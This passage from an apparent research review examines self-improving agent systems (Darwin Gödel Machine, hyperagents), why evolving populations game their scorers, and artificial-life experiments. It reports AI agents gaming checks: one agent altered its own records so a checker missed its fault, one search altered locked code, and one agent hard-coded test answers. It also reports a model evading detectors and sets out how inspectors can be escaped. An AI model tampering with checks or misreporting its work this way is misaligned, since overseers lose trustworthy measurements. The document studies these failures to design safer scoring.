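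Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one of its features:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always changes the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

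The version without an archive is a weak comparison, because after a harmful change it has to continue from the damaged agent. Being able to return to the best agent accounts for 16.7 of the 27 points that the archive adds on SWE-bench. The other 10.3 points come from also letting the search continue from weaker agents. The best SWE-bench agent descends from two agents that scored below their parents.

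Self-modification had a similar effect. The score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points when the first agent made all the changes, and by 30 when improved agents could make them. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change.

Cost limits the amount of evidence. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or self-modification cost about $10,000 each. All versions ran for the same number of iterations, but not on the same budget. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there is repeatable. The weaker versions have only one figure each, and on Polyglot the best of them is just four tasks behind the full system.

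#### Transfer to other models and tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark that had played no part in their selection:

| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
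| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench passed these tests convincingly. On Polyglot, it did almost as well as the agent evolved there. The Polyglot agent hardly helped the two Claude models, perhaps because its code mainly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues describe both agents as general, but the lower half of the table gives little support for this.

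### Hyperagents

Self-modification helps the Darwin Gödel Machine because its task is programming, and an agent that programs better is also better at rewriting itself. Getting better at a task such as reviewing papers gives an agent no such advantage. The Darwin Gödel Machine also never changes the step that proposes improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed both limits by splitting each agent into a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which rewrites the code of both. The agents could not change the tests, the language model or, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen.

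On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. In other runs, they worked on two tasks at once. The first was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The second was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forwards, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The figures are medians of five runs with 100 iterations each:

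| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| First meta agent makes all the changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored zero on paper review because it answered in the wrong format. One evolved agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent can score about 50% without any judgement. The improvement in judgement is therefore closer to 20 points than to 71. Most of the runs with zeros further down the table seem never to have fixed the format, so they are poor evidence about how archives or self-modification affect judgement.

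The robot task is a better comparison. The human-designed reward is simply for height, so the robot learns to stand tall and keep still. Hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made it jump. They did significantly better than both versions with a part removed, but not significantly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand. With five pairs of runs, an exact two-sided signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so the reported p < 0.05 must come from a one-sided or approximate test. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a run used about 84 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

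#### Does a better way of improving transfer?

To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to problems from mathematical olympiads. They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, stopped its meta agent from changing and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. The scores show how much the best of these improved on the starting agent:

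| What they transferred | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is strong evidence that the meta agents had learned a procedure that works outside the tasks it evolved on. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain when Zhang and colleagues transferred them.

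The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting agent again scored zero because of the format, so part of the 0.62 is grading ability that the language model already had. The first meta agent also set a very low standard, since its whole instruction was to modify any part of the code. The evolved meta agents analysed earlier results, tracked scores, kept notes on what had worked and checked whether an agent was giving nearly everything the same answer. A person could have put much of this into a paragraph of instructions, and a meta agent given that paragraph would be a fairer comparison.

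There is less evidence that the improvements build on one another. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 200 iterations on the grading task with the meta agents free to change. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Transferred hyperagents had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations without changing their meta agents. The transferred procedure gave the search a head start, but there is no sign here that the search accelerated further, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

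#### Judging agents by their descendants

For these transfers, Zhang and colleagues did not simply choose the agents with the highest scores. They rated each agent $i$ by how much its descendants improved on it:

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\, 0.6^{\,\text{dist}(i,j)},$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of its descendants and $\text{dist}(i,j)$ the number of generations between the two. Suppose an agent scores 0.30 and has two offspring with scores of 0.20 and 0.40, and a grandchild with 0.60. Its rating is $(-0.06+0.06+0.108)/3 = 0.036$. An agent that scores 0.60 and has three equally good offspring gets a rating of zero, so the rule prefers the weaker ancestor.

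*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses a measure of a whole family's productivity to guide the search itself. This directly addresses the problem of low-scoring ancestors, but only for agents that already have descendants. The formula above also favours agents whose own scores were low by bad luck, since their descendants tend to look better by comparison.

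### Sharing across lineages

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent inherits code from a single parent. If one branch develops a better search tool and another a better way of running tests, no agent has both until one branch reinvents the other's improvement. Hyperagents can avoid some of this duplication because their meta agents have access to the whole archive.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system centred on sharing, which selects and develops groups of agents whose members learn from one another's experience. The paper reports much better performance than individual evolution with the same number of agents. It attributes the gains mainly to better working procedures and tool use, and reports that the gains transferred to both GPT and Claude models. Agents without bugs could also guide repairs to buggy ones, so the system recovered in fewer iterations. Qi and colleagues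 used this system as a comparison for their market.

The advantage may arise because the best agents combine early discoveries that would otherwise remain in separate branches. However, agents that copy one another's solutions also become more alike, so a group that shares too early could lose the variety that an archive is meant to preserve.

### Which discoveries are reusable?

When an agent revises its own code, the changes may not help on other tasks. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had language models build their own harnesses, the software through which they play unfamiliar puzzle games. Each model then revised its harness twice after seeing its results on five games. Over 27 independent lineages, the average score rose by 8.4 points out of 100 on those five games but by 2.8 points on 20 other games, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. Twelve of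 the 27 lineages got worse on the other games.

None of the models chose to keep an earlier version. When Lehmann and Vahdati later selected the version from each lineage's three that scored highest on the five games, the average gain on the other games rose to 4.5 points (interval 0.8 to 8.7). They chose this rule after the experiment, but the result suggests that even an archive of three versions can help. The models also made only two revisions, while the self-improving systems ran for 80 or more iterations and had more time to discard bad ideas.

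The evolved code from SWE-bench contains at least one reusable abstraction by the standard of a transfer test, since it helped with two other models and a different benchmark. The hyperagents' procedure for making improvements also qualifies, because it worked on a new kind of task. A set of constants tuned for one mathematical problem does not qualify, however high its score. Whether the language model invented a part or recalled it matters only for deciding if the search discovered anything new, not for this test.

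It is still unclear which parts of these agents produce the benefit, because the transfer tests used whole agents or whole meta agents. The benefit could plausibly come from the notes that hyperagents keep about earlier attempts, or from the tool for replacing specific pieces of text. Researchers could test the notes by deleting them from a transferred meta agent and repeating the 50 attempts at the grading task. If the gain stayed near 0.62, the lineage would have inherited the notes without needing them for the gain.

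## When does a population learn to game its scorer?

A population learns to game its scorer when an inheritable change can raise the score without serving the scorer's purpose, and the search tries enough variants to find that change. A high score can also be due to luck, which offspring do not inherit. A larger search affects gaming and luck differently, and they need different remedies.

### Selecting lucky scores

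Suppose a variant's score is its true quality plus an independent random error. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If a designer tests $n$ variants and keeps the highest scorer, its expected quality is

$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},$$

where $m_n$ is the expected largest value among $n$ standard normal draws. This is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

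With $\sigma = 1$, the best of 10 variants has an expected quality of about 1.1, and the best of 1,000 about 2.3. The expected error is equally large, so the score overstates quality by a factor of two. Testing more variants still produces a better winner, even with $\sigma = 3$, when error makes up nine tenths of the winning score. Expected quality then rises from about 0.5 for the best of 10 to 1.0 for the best of 1,000.

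This result depends on extreme errors being very rare. Under the standard normal distribution, an error of 5 is about 90 times rarer than an error of 4, so a very high score usually needs some quality as well. Heavy-tailed errors have far more extreme values. If the frequency of an error of size $e$ falls as $1/e^3$, an error of 101 is only 3% rarer than one of 100. The highest score in a large sample then almost always comes from an extreme error, and the winner's quality is close to the population average. (Some of the gain survives if quality is heavy-tailed too.)

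For example, let one variant in 1,000 trigger a fault that adds a random bonus of between 100 and 10,000 points to its score:

| Variants tested | Winner's expected quality, normal error only | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The fault hardly matters in a small search, but in a large one it decides the winner almost every time.

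### Inheriting an exploit

An exploit that offspring inherit can keep paying for generations after a single discovery. If each new variant has probability $p$ of containing the exploit, the chance that at least one of $N$ variants has it is

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

If each variant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting the scorer, a search of 1,000 variants will turn up an exploit about 10% of the time. This rises to about 86% for a search of 20,000 variants, such as 200 generations of 100 agents.

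Selection then spreads the exploit. If it doubles the number of copies an agent leaves, the descendants of a single carrier among 100 agents make up half the population after about seven generations and 99% after about 14. If the number of copies is Poisson-distributed, a lone carrier's line still dies out by chance about one time in five. This lowers the chance of at least one lasting takeover from 86% to about 80%, ignoring discoveries made too late in the run to spread.

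If an exploit adds a fixed bonus to the score, selection among the agents that carry it still favours real quality. If it gives every carrier the maximum score, they all tie, and mutations can gradually destroy the abilities that earlier generations evolved.

Repeating the same test with fresh randomness distinguishes a lucky score from an exploit. In the normal example, the best of 1,000 variants scores about 4.6 when selected but averages 2.3 on a retest. A variant that exploits the scorer does just as well on the retest, so detecting it requires a different measure of the intended goal.

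### Cases from digital evolution

Researchers had told one another stories about gaming for decades before *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 of them. In one, from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by how fast they moved along the ground. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but some evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Sims had to let the creatures settle before he measured their speed.

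In another case, a program-repair system called GenProg was evolving a fix for a faulty sorting program. The test checked whether the output was in order, and one evolved program passed by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

A population can evolve to get around a fix, as Charles Ofria found. He wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by comparing each organism's replication rate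 with its ancestors' rates during the experiment itself.

These stories show that simple selection can produce gaming without a language model or any understanding of the test. We can't tell from them how common gaming is, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best of 90 submissions and did not count the runs in which nothing odd happened. Free money in Hayek's market and physics errors in hide-and-seek gave agents similar opportunities to game the scorer.

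### When a language model writes the variants

A language model can read the code around a task and write a working shortcut in one edit, which probably makes many exploits far more likely than they would be under random mutation. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced such an exploit in a side experiment. Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop the language model from writing out an imaginary tool call with made-up results instead of running the tool. They tested each agent on three programming tasks and scored it from 0 to 2 by how well it avoided this fault.

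After 150 iterations, the highest-scoring agent had a perfect 2.0, reached after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still had the fault. Against its instructions, it had changed its own records so that the checker could no longer detect the fault. Another agent scored 1.67 without gaming the checker, so choosing the highest score would have selected the wrong agent. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

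A population can game its scorer without tampering if a check is missing. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is limited. Two of four runs scored 95.6, the same as a model with no limit, because their programs kept more than the limit allowed and the scorer did not check. After the researchers fixed this, a later run altered code that was supposed to be locked.

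In *Harmony Harness* (2026), researchers evolved the software around a coding model so that the model's code would both work and resist attack. One version of the search gave the model the grader's raw error messages and accepted any change that did not reduce the share of working code. This version scored 100% on all three measures over the 30 search tasks, compared with a combined score of 46.7% for the original software, but the paper calls the perfect score an artefact. The researchers also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on these tasks, and it repeatedly produced agents that hard-coded the tasks' pattern of crashes.

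### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured gaming across 30 programming tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, coding agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests. A second set was hidden and not used in the search. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests check them in combination. The gaming score is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

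Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explains only part of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

The clearest case of selection came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The search method, AIDE, grows a tree of candidate programs and expands the one with the highest visible score. It had two very different candidates:

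| Candidate | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored answers to the visible tests, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

AIDE chose the table. A weak but real compiler was available, and selection on the visible score discarded it.

Selection explains less of the overall gap. Zhao and colleagues also tried a method that keeps refining one program and returns the last version, without choosing among candidates. With Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 points under this method and under both methods that select. Claude Code therefore produced programs that fitted the visible tests too closely even without selection. With the other coding agents, the effect of the search method was inconsistent.

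The gap also has causes other than gaming. Deliberate shortcuts like the table were rare. Far more often, the agents had built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and its code for grouping results could not use columns that came from joining two tables. An unfinished program could fail in the same way without any gaming. Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests, and found a gap of 14.5 points. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the tests used in its development did not cover.

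In an earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix to the paper, agents rewrote small programs for graphics chips to make them faster. The visible score was each program's speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with the new code. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that improved on the visible score was 26 percentage points higher than the share that improved on the hidden score. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 percentage points. Some of this growth may be due to luck, because any measured speedup counted as an improvement and a longer search has more chances of getting a fast timing by chance.

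### Selection, prompts and training

Gaming doesn't require a population. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of using a score: choosing among a model's outputs, revising its prompt, and training its weights. The paper runs no new experiments on language models, but it works through an exact example with five possible outputs:

| Output | Chance of appearing | True quality | Score |
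|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The scorer ranks the first three correctly but overrates the two rare outputs. If someone generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the averages are:

| Outputs generated | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
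| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A small search usually finds the good output c. With 100 outputs, the search nearly always picks d or e, and the result is worse on average than a random pick. This process selects among variants, but it has only one round and no inheritance.

Wahi used mathematical stand-ins for the other two methods. The stand-in for training first raised true quality to 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 as optimisation continued. The stand-in for prompt revision finished at 0.60 because its limits kept it from concentrating on output e. But prompt revision isn't safer in general, since its stand-in fell to 0.04 with a second scorer that overrates the common output a. Choosing the higher-scoring of just two outputs also lowered quality, from 0.31 to 0.18. The damage depends on which mistakes the scorer makes and how easily the method can exploit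 them.

The paper also cites a real case from Wahi's earlier work, in which a system repeatedly revised a prompt and a language model judged the results. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the judge accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. The revision resembles an inherited exploit, because the prompt carries the trick into every later answer.

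Other results come from training a single model, with no selection among competing agents. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that small models trained on difficult machine-learning tasks learned to shuffle the sample answers and submit them. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that improve by setting themselves tasks and solving them. Under the R-Zero method, a four-billion-parameter model's resistance to gaming fell from 56.1% to 29.3%. When a separate language model supervised the training, resistance was 53.7%. But one model's resistance rose with self-training, from 53.7% to 58.5%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/41, so the test probably had only 41 items.

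### A lineage that gamed less

Selection can also reduce gaming. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, evolved an agent that improves code, using a system called AIDE² with two loops:

1. An outer agent rewrites the code of the best research agent so far.
2. In the inner loop, the new agent works on a set of tasks with a fixed budget for each. It receives a public score for every solution it tries.
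3. It submits one solution per task, and the system grades these on private data.
4. The new agent replaces the old one only if its average private grade is higher.

Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested agents from this lineage on writing programs for graphics chips, a kind of task that the selection had not used. They counted a program as gaming if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but, when run inside a model's training, either kept less than half of that speedup or crashed.

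| Agent | Gaming rate over 38 cases |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| After rewrite 47 | 39% |
| After rewrite 85 | 32% |
| Human-designed agent | 39% |

Keeping the public and private scores separate is a plausible reason for the decline. A solution that fits only the public data earns a poor private grade, so an agent that submits many such solutions is less likely to replace its parent. The loop therefore selects against one form of gaming, even though the grade doesn't include the gaming rate. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on public scores might have accepted them.

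However, Srikanth and colleagues do not know which changes caused the decline. The final agent had a new search policy, much shorter prompts and an instruction to prefer solutions that would hold up on private data. It also had a rule against picking solutions with one lucky high score, but when the researchers replayed the runs, this rule never changed the choice. Any of the other changes, alone or together, could have reduced gaming. The study also had no comparison lineage selected on public scores, which would have shown whether the private grade mattered.

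The numbers are also small. The gaming rate fell from 55% to 32%, or from 21 cases to 12, and the final agent beat the human-designed one by only three cases. A program that achieves no speedup does not count as gaming, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean more real improvements. But results on four other benchmarks suggest that the agents had become more capable.

The separation wasn't complete either. One private scoring script had a fault that made it mark every test case as failed whenever one failed, and the final agent's code included a patch for this fault. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as an honest repair, and it seems to have been one, but an agent that can repair the scoring process may also be able to corrupt it.

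### Hidden and changing tests

Hidden tests work best against memorised answers. But the search loses useful feedback, because an agent can't repair a failure it never learns about. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. Adding visible tests seems to help when the agent can do the work but lacks feedback.

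A hidden test also stops being independent once designers use it to select variants. Suppose 50 variants would each solve half of all possible tasks, and a designer picks the one that does best on 100 hidden tasks. By luck, the winner will score about 61% instead of 50%. An unbiased estimate needs another set of tasks not used for selection, and each new set takes time to write.

Changing the tests regularly makes memorising less useful. An agent that has stored 50 answers gets full marks on a fixed test of those 50 questions. If each test instead draws 50 questions from a pool of 10,000, the stored answers will cover, on average, only one question every four tests. Changing the tests also makes selection noisier. When two agents take separate 50-question tests, there is a more than one-in-four chance that an agent that can solve 55% of the pool will score below one that can solve 50%. Giving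 all the agents in a generation the same new test removes some of this noise.

Neither method helps if the scorer makes the same mistake on every test, as a judge that prefers certain words would.

### Separate scorers and inspectors

The most basic separation keeps agents from changing the scorer. *Evo-Bench* (2026) describes a setup in which an evolving system may read its results, including the expected answers, but can write only to its own workspace. The scoring code runs elsewhere. This takes little effort and prevents tampering, but agents can still exploit a scorer they cannot change.

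A second scorer can help if it has different weaknesses. Suppose one variant in 10,000 exploits each scorer, and an agent gains only if the same variant exploits both. If the exploits are independent, the chance of finding such a variant among 20,000 is about 0.02%. If a tenth of the variants that exploit one scorer also exploit the other, the chance is 18%. Averaging the scores protects less, because an agent can gain by exploiting only one scorer. Language-model judges may well share weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers.

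An inspector can also look for exploits directly. *Frontis-MA1* uses a language model to check code before running it and penalises suspected gaming. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent inspects every candidate that passes the test and bars those it suspects of using an exploit from becoming parents. If this agent caught 90% of the candidates carrying an exploit at random, an exploit that would otherwise leave two copies per carrier would leave only 0.2 and soon die out. But if the agent always missed one version of the exploit, offspring would inherit that version and escape detection too. *Evo-Bench* reports that one model evaded its detectors.

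Inspecting every candidate takes extra computation, and an inspector may reject an original solution because it looks suspicious. The inspector must also recognise tricks nobody expected. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that users of AlphaEvolve often encountered gaming, including a program that changed what the length of a list meant. An assistant that criticised the scoring rules before each search caught many common problems, but gaming still emerged during the searches.

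Asking an agent to inspect its own work is less reliable. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, a review after each apparent improvement reduced gaming on graphics-chip programs from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of algorithm problems, however, gaming rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same review.

### Scorers that evolve

A scorer can change in response to exploits, much as Hillis's test lists evolved to expose faulty sorting networks. This can close loopholes that a fixed scorer would leave open, but scores from different generations are no longer comparable.

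The larger risk is that the scorer and the agents adapt to each other's mistakes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that they can settle on shared errors and argues that the process needs outside evidence, such as human preferences. Sorting networks have a reliable outside check, but evidence about an essay or a research plan has to come from people or from later results, which are both slow and expensive to get.

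### Limits on selection pressure

Designers can also test fewer variants, stop earlier or give high scores less influence on who reproduces. These changes reduce both gaming and real progress. In the example with normal distributions, testing 10 variants instead of 1,000 lowers the winner's expected quality from 2.3 to 1.1 and the chance of finding the one-in-10,000 exploit from about 10% to 0.1%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the exploit would do.

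Limiting what each variant may change can be a better trade-off. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that gaming was more frequent and harder to spot when language models could rewrite whole files than when they made small edits. But small edits make it harder to reach a design that needs a complete rewrite. The limit also needs to be enforced, as we saw with the search that altered supposedly locked code.

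Smaller generations offer little protection if the search runs for longer. Two thousand rounds of 10 variants and 20 rounds of 1,000 both produce 20,000 variants, so both have an 86% chance of finding the exploit. An open-ended search has no planned last round, so it will eventually find the exploit if the chance per variant never falls. The designer therefore has to keep checking for as long as the search runs.

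## What evolves when no one sets the goal?

When selection works only through survival and copying, traits spread if they help their carriers last longer or make more copies, whether or not anybody wants them. There is no scorer to game, but the population can still fill up with parasites or destroy its own food supply. Simulations of this kind have produced complex behaviour, but so far no good evidence of reusable abstractions.

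*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that ordinary evolutionary algorithms keep the population size constant, while in nature it changes with births and deaths and can fall to zero. Self-replicating programs are closer to nature in this respect. The designer still decides how the world works, such as how much energy a movement uses, but does not choose which behaviours lead to more copies.

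### Parasites in Tierra

The best-known early example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Tierra's programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program himself, an "ancestor" of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Random mutations altered the copies, and when memory filled up, Tierra deleted mainly the oldest programs.

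Parasites soon appeared that exploited the replication code of other programs (Schmidgall, 2021, *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*). A typical parasite had only 45 instructions because it had lost its own copying routine. It searched nearby memory for a neighbour's routine and ran that instead. If copying time is proportional to length, it makes about 1.8 copies in the time the ancestor needs for one. But it cannot copy itself without a host nearby, so its advantage shrinks as parasites crowd out the hosts.

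The hosts evolved defences. Some became resistant, so parasites could no longer use their copying routine. Others became "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the code took control of the parasite's processor and used it to make more hyper-parasites. Later, programs evolved that could copy themselves only in groups of similar programs, and new cheats exploited those groups.

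Tierra had no rules like Hayek's, which made agents pay for what they used, so parasites could benefit while harming their hosts. The parasites did reuse the hosts' copying routine, which worked for programs of different lengths. But Ray had written that routine, and it only ever did one job, so its reuse is not evidence that evolution discovered an abstraction.

A population can also run down its resources without parasites. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes self-replicating programs that need energy to run. Even with stealing disabled, populations whose programs copied themselves more often tended to end up with less energy.

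### Self-replicators from random code

Tierra started with a program that could already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked whether self-replicators would arise from random code. Their main experiment used a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as moving a pointer or copying a byte. In each round, or epoch, three things happened:

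1. The system picked random pairs of programs and joined each pair into a string of 128 bytes.
2. It ran the string for a limited time. The code could overwrite any part of the string, including the instructions themselves.
3. It split the string in half and returned both halves to the soup.

The system never copied or deleted programs, so a program could multiply only by writing its own code over its partner's. In 40% of 1,000 runs, stable self-replicators appeared within 16,000 epochs. One of them copied itself backwards, which worked because its code was a palindrome.

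Once a good self-replicator exists, it spreads quickly. Suppose every program joins one pair per epoch, and the self-replicator overwrites its partner whenever its own code comes first. If its share of the soup is $p$, its share one epoch later is on average

$$p' = \frac{p\,(3-p)}{2}.$$

As long as a self-replicating program is rare, its numbers grow by half each epoch, so copies of a single program fill more than half the soup in about 29 epochs. Nearly all of the wait is for the first self-replicator to appear.

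The researchers also found self-replicators in other programming languages and in the instruction sets of two old microprocessors. None arose in SUBLEQ, a minimal language in which even the shortest handwritten self-replicator is much longer than those that arose elsewhere.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a team with some of the same members, re-examined this. They built a detector that runs a program next to random partners and checks whether working copies survive several rounds. They then compared the soup with simply generating random programs:

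| Source of programs | Programs tested per self-replicator found |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, also favouring the byte 64 | 94,000 |

(The byte 64 helps by making it easier to start copying at exactly the partner's first byte.) The soup is therefore not an unusually good way to search for self-replicators. But the two fastest methods depend on someone knowing which bytes are useful. When Knierim and colleagues mutated programs gradually, at rates similar to those in the soup but without favouring any bytes, they needed at least 200 million programs per self-replicator.

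They also tested whether self-replicators grow out of smaller pieces that programs had copied earlier, by cancelling any interaction that would have stacked too many layers of copied pieces. Even a limit of two layers only somewhat delayed the first self-replicators, though such limits kept them from taking over the soup. So the first self-replicators did not depend on reusing parts. We can't tell from this experiment whether programs reuse parts after the takeover.

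*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) added tasks to a similar system. Programs that solved the polynomial assigned to their region interacted with others more often. Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve linear, quadratic or cubic tasks. People set a goal for this selection by choosing the polynomials, but they did not build in reproduction, which had to evolve.

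### Large ecologies of neural networks

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues studied agents in worlds of up to about a million grid cells, with populations of more than 60,000. Each agent had its own neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. The agents received no reward, had no memory and did not learn during their lives. Each offspring inherited its single parent's network with small random changes, which were the only source of new behaviour.

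Agents needed water, energy and biomass. Every action used some water and energy, and a parent had to collect enough spare biomass to make its offspring's body. The total biomass never changed. When an agent died, its biomass stayed where it fell, and energy slowly grew on any biomass that no agent was carrying. Agents could also kill others and eat what they left behind.

#### Getting lost and mining

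In the "Beach" world, which had sea and dry land, agents without a sense of direction could cause the whole population to die out. In one run on a 256 × 256 grid, all the agents that started on land had died of thirst by step 5,000, while those in the water multiplied. Some of their descendants then wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died there. Each death moved biomass from the sea to the land, until the sea could no longer feed the population. The last agent died around step 185,000.

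Other populations had a compass that told each agent which of four directions it was facing. In these, some lineages evolved to walk inland, eat the accumulated biomass and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this "mining", and count it as present when unclaimed biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. They ran each combination four times, for up to two million steps:

| Grid | Agents at the start | With compass: mined / died out | Without compass: mined / died out |
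|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 4 |

A further analysis of 192 runs on two grid sizes supports this pattern. Populations on the 512 × 512 grid died out at about 4% of the rate of those on the 128 × 128 grid, and mining emerged at about six times the rate. The compass increased the rate at which mining emerged even more, by a factor of about 35.

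Mining occurred more reliably in larger worlds, but it was not more thorough. The first mining event removed 82% of the land's biomass on the smallest grid, averaged over the two runs that had one, and 14% on the largest. If the threshold had been 20% instead of 10%, none of the first events on the largest grid would have counted as mining.

#### Why did size help?

On the 256 × 256 grid, populations that began with 128 agents mined as often as those that began with 8,192, because they all soon reached a similar size. Populations with more food did mine more often.

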